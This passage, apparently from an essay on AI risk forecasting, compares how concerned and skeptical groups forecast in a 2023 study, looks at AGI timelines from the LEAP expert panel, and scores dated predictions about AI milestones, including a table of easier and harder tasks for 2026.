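Whether this counts depends on what "disable" and "AI system" mean. Stopping a group of running agents disables those agents, but the model behind them still exists and the company can start it again. The wording doesn't require the shutdown to be permanent, so yes seems the more natural answer. But someone who pictured a company destroying a rogue model would answer no.

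A yes answer would favor the concerned group's forecasts by 6 to 1. Both groups would be more worried than if the answer were no, but as with most of the study's questions, they would remain far apart on the probability of catastrophe, with medians of 30% for the concerned and 0.2% for the skeptics.

### Saying and doing

In the spring of 2023, the concerned participants in the same study forecast how they would react to new policies, and then some of them reacted to real ones. Their reactions didn't match the forecasts well, which Rosenberg and colleagues call an apparent inconsistency.

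A US requirement to test AI systems before deployment would have made no difference to the concerned group's median for U. The median would be 20% if the US adopted at least four of twelve policy ideas listed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and about 23% if it didn't. Yet three members of the group lowered their estimates during the study because of news about policy or public opinion. One was the member who went from 60% to 30%. Another went from 25% to 20%, saying that important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after concluding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt some useful regulation.

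The mismatch is smaller than it first appears, because the group took some policies seriously. An enforced international pause of at least six months would have lowered its median to 9%, though the group gave such a pause only a 5% chance. Participants also spent an hour on a version of the question about Muehlhauser's list that required five policies. Their median was 18% if the US adopted them and about 28% if it didn't, a difference more than three times the one in the ten-minute version, so some of the inconsistency may come from quick answers.

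The conflicting responses to public opinion are harder to explain away. One of the study's questions was whether at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2030 poll. The concerned group's median for U was 25% if they did and 20.5% if they didn't, so public alarm would have made the typical member more worried. But the participant who went from 60% to 30% cited a shift in public awareness as one reason for becoming less worried.

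Both reactions can make sense. Early public worry about AI may push governments to act in time, but if the public ranks AI above the economy and health care in 2030, it has probably seen something go badly wrong. The participants were also three individuals, while the medians describe a group of eleven. Even so, a researcher with only the conditional forecasts would have expected news of growing concern to leave this group unmoved or slightly more afraid.

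Part of the difficulty is that a question must name a precise event that a judge can check, while people often react to a general impression. The three noticed that governments, newspapers and prominent researchers were all taking the subject more seriously at once, and none of them waited for a particular law. A question about "governments taking AI seriously" would have been closer to what influenced them, but two people could argue for years over whether it had happened.

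### Have the forecasters moved since?

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, with new questions about AI roughly every month. The institute also surveys superforecasters so it can compare them with the experts again.

The superforecasters no longer appear to expect AGI later than the domain experts do. In 2022, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. In the institute's June 2026 report on AI timelines, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert on the panel thought 80% likely, so they would be later without that assumption.

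Participants in the 2023 study estimated the chance that an AI system would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The skeptics, most of them superforecasters themselves, put it at 19%, and the concerned group put it at 33%. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a more recent survey by the institute about ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters' 2024 performance. The median superforecaster expected AI to surpass that performance by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

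Neither comparison follows the same people answering the same question. The 2022 experts were specialists in the tournament's subjects, while LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers who may expect slower change. The AGI questions also differ, since Bostrom could affirm AGI on any grounds, but LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The team of ten in the 2023 question would probably be harder to beat than the ForecastBench mark. Still, superforecasters now expect at least as much from AI in the near term as the experts do, which was not true in 2022.

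These results provide no evidence about catastrophe. A superforecaster can move their AGI forecast decades earlier and still think that killing everyone is too hard for the earlier date to matter much. Many skeptics held this view in 2023. The question those skeptics found most informative was whether the tournament's superforecasters would be more worried by 2030. The institute could ask those superforecasters every year instead of waiting until then.

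### Predictions with no opponent

The scenario *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded those about 2025 and judged that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. This is a useful check on the group's own timelines, and few of its critics have tested their predictions in a similar way.

The grades can't be used as evidence for one camp over another, because no one in the other camp had put probabilities on the same predictions. Some of the predictions, such as high benchmark scores, probably didn't divide the camps. A prediction that came true late is even harder to use, because it counts against the scenario's date but could still favor the scenario over a skeptic's view that the event was decades away.

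The forecaster in Planned Obsolescence had no opponent either but did attach probabilities. In January 2026 they chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. They scored the list in mid-August with a good deal of help from two AI models:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
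| --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Match a top player's early results at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not done |
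| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguable |

Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, a year too late to count toward Christiano's prediction about the hardest problem. The forecaster concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than they had expected.

The table shows AI only a little ahead of schedule, mostly because of mathematics. If the probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of December. By August, with more than four months to go, AI had done two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. But ten tasks are too few to tell a good forecaster from one who is slightly too cautious.

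The same January post had given probabilities for much larger changes, including an intelligence explosion. The forecaster declined to raise these automatically, for two reasons. Before the results came in, people the forecaster respected had said these probabilities were probably somewhat too high. The forecaster had also chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.
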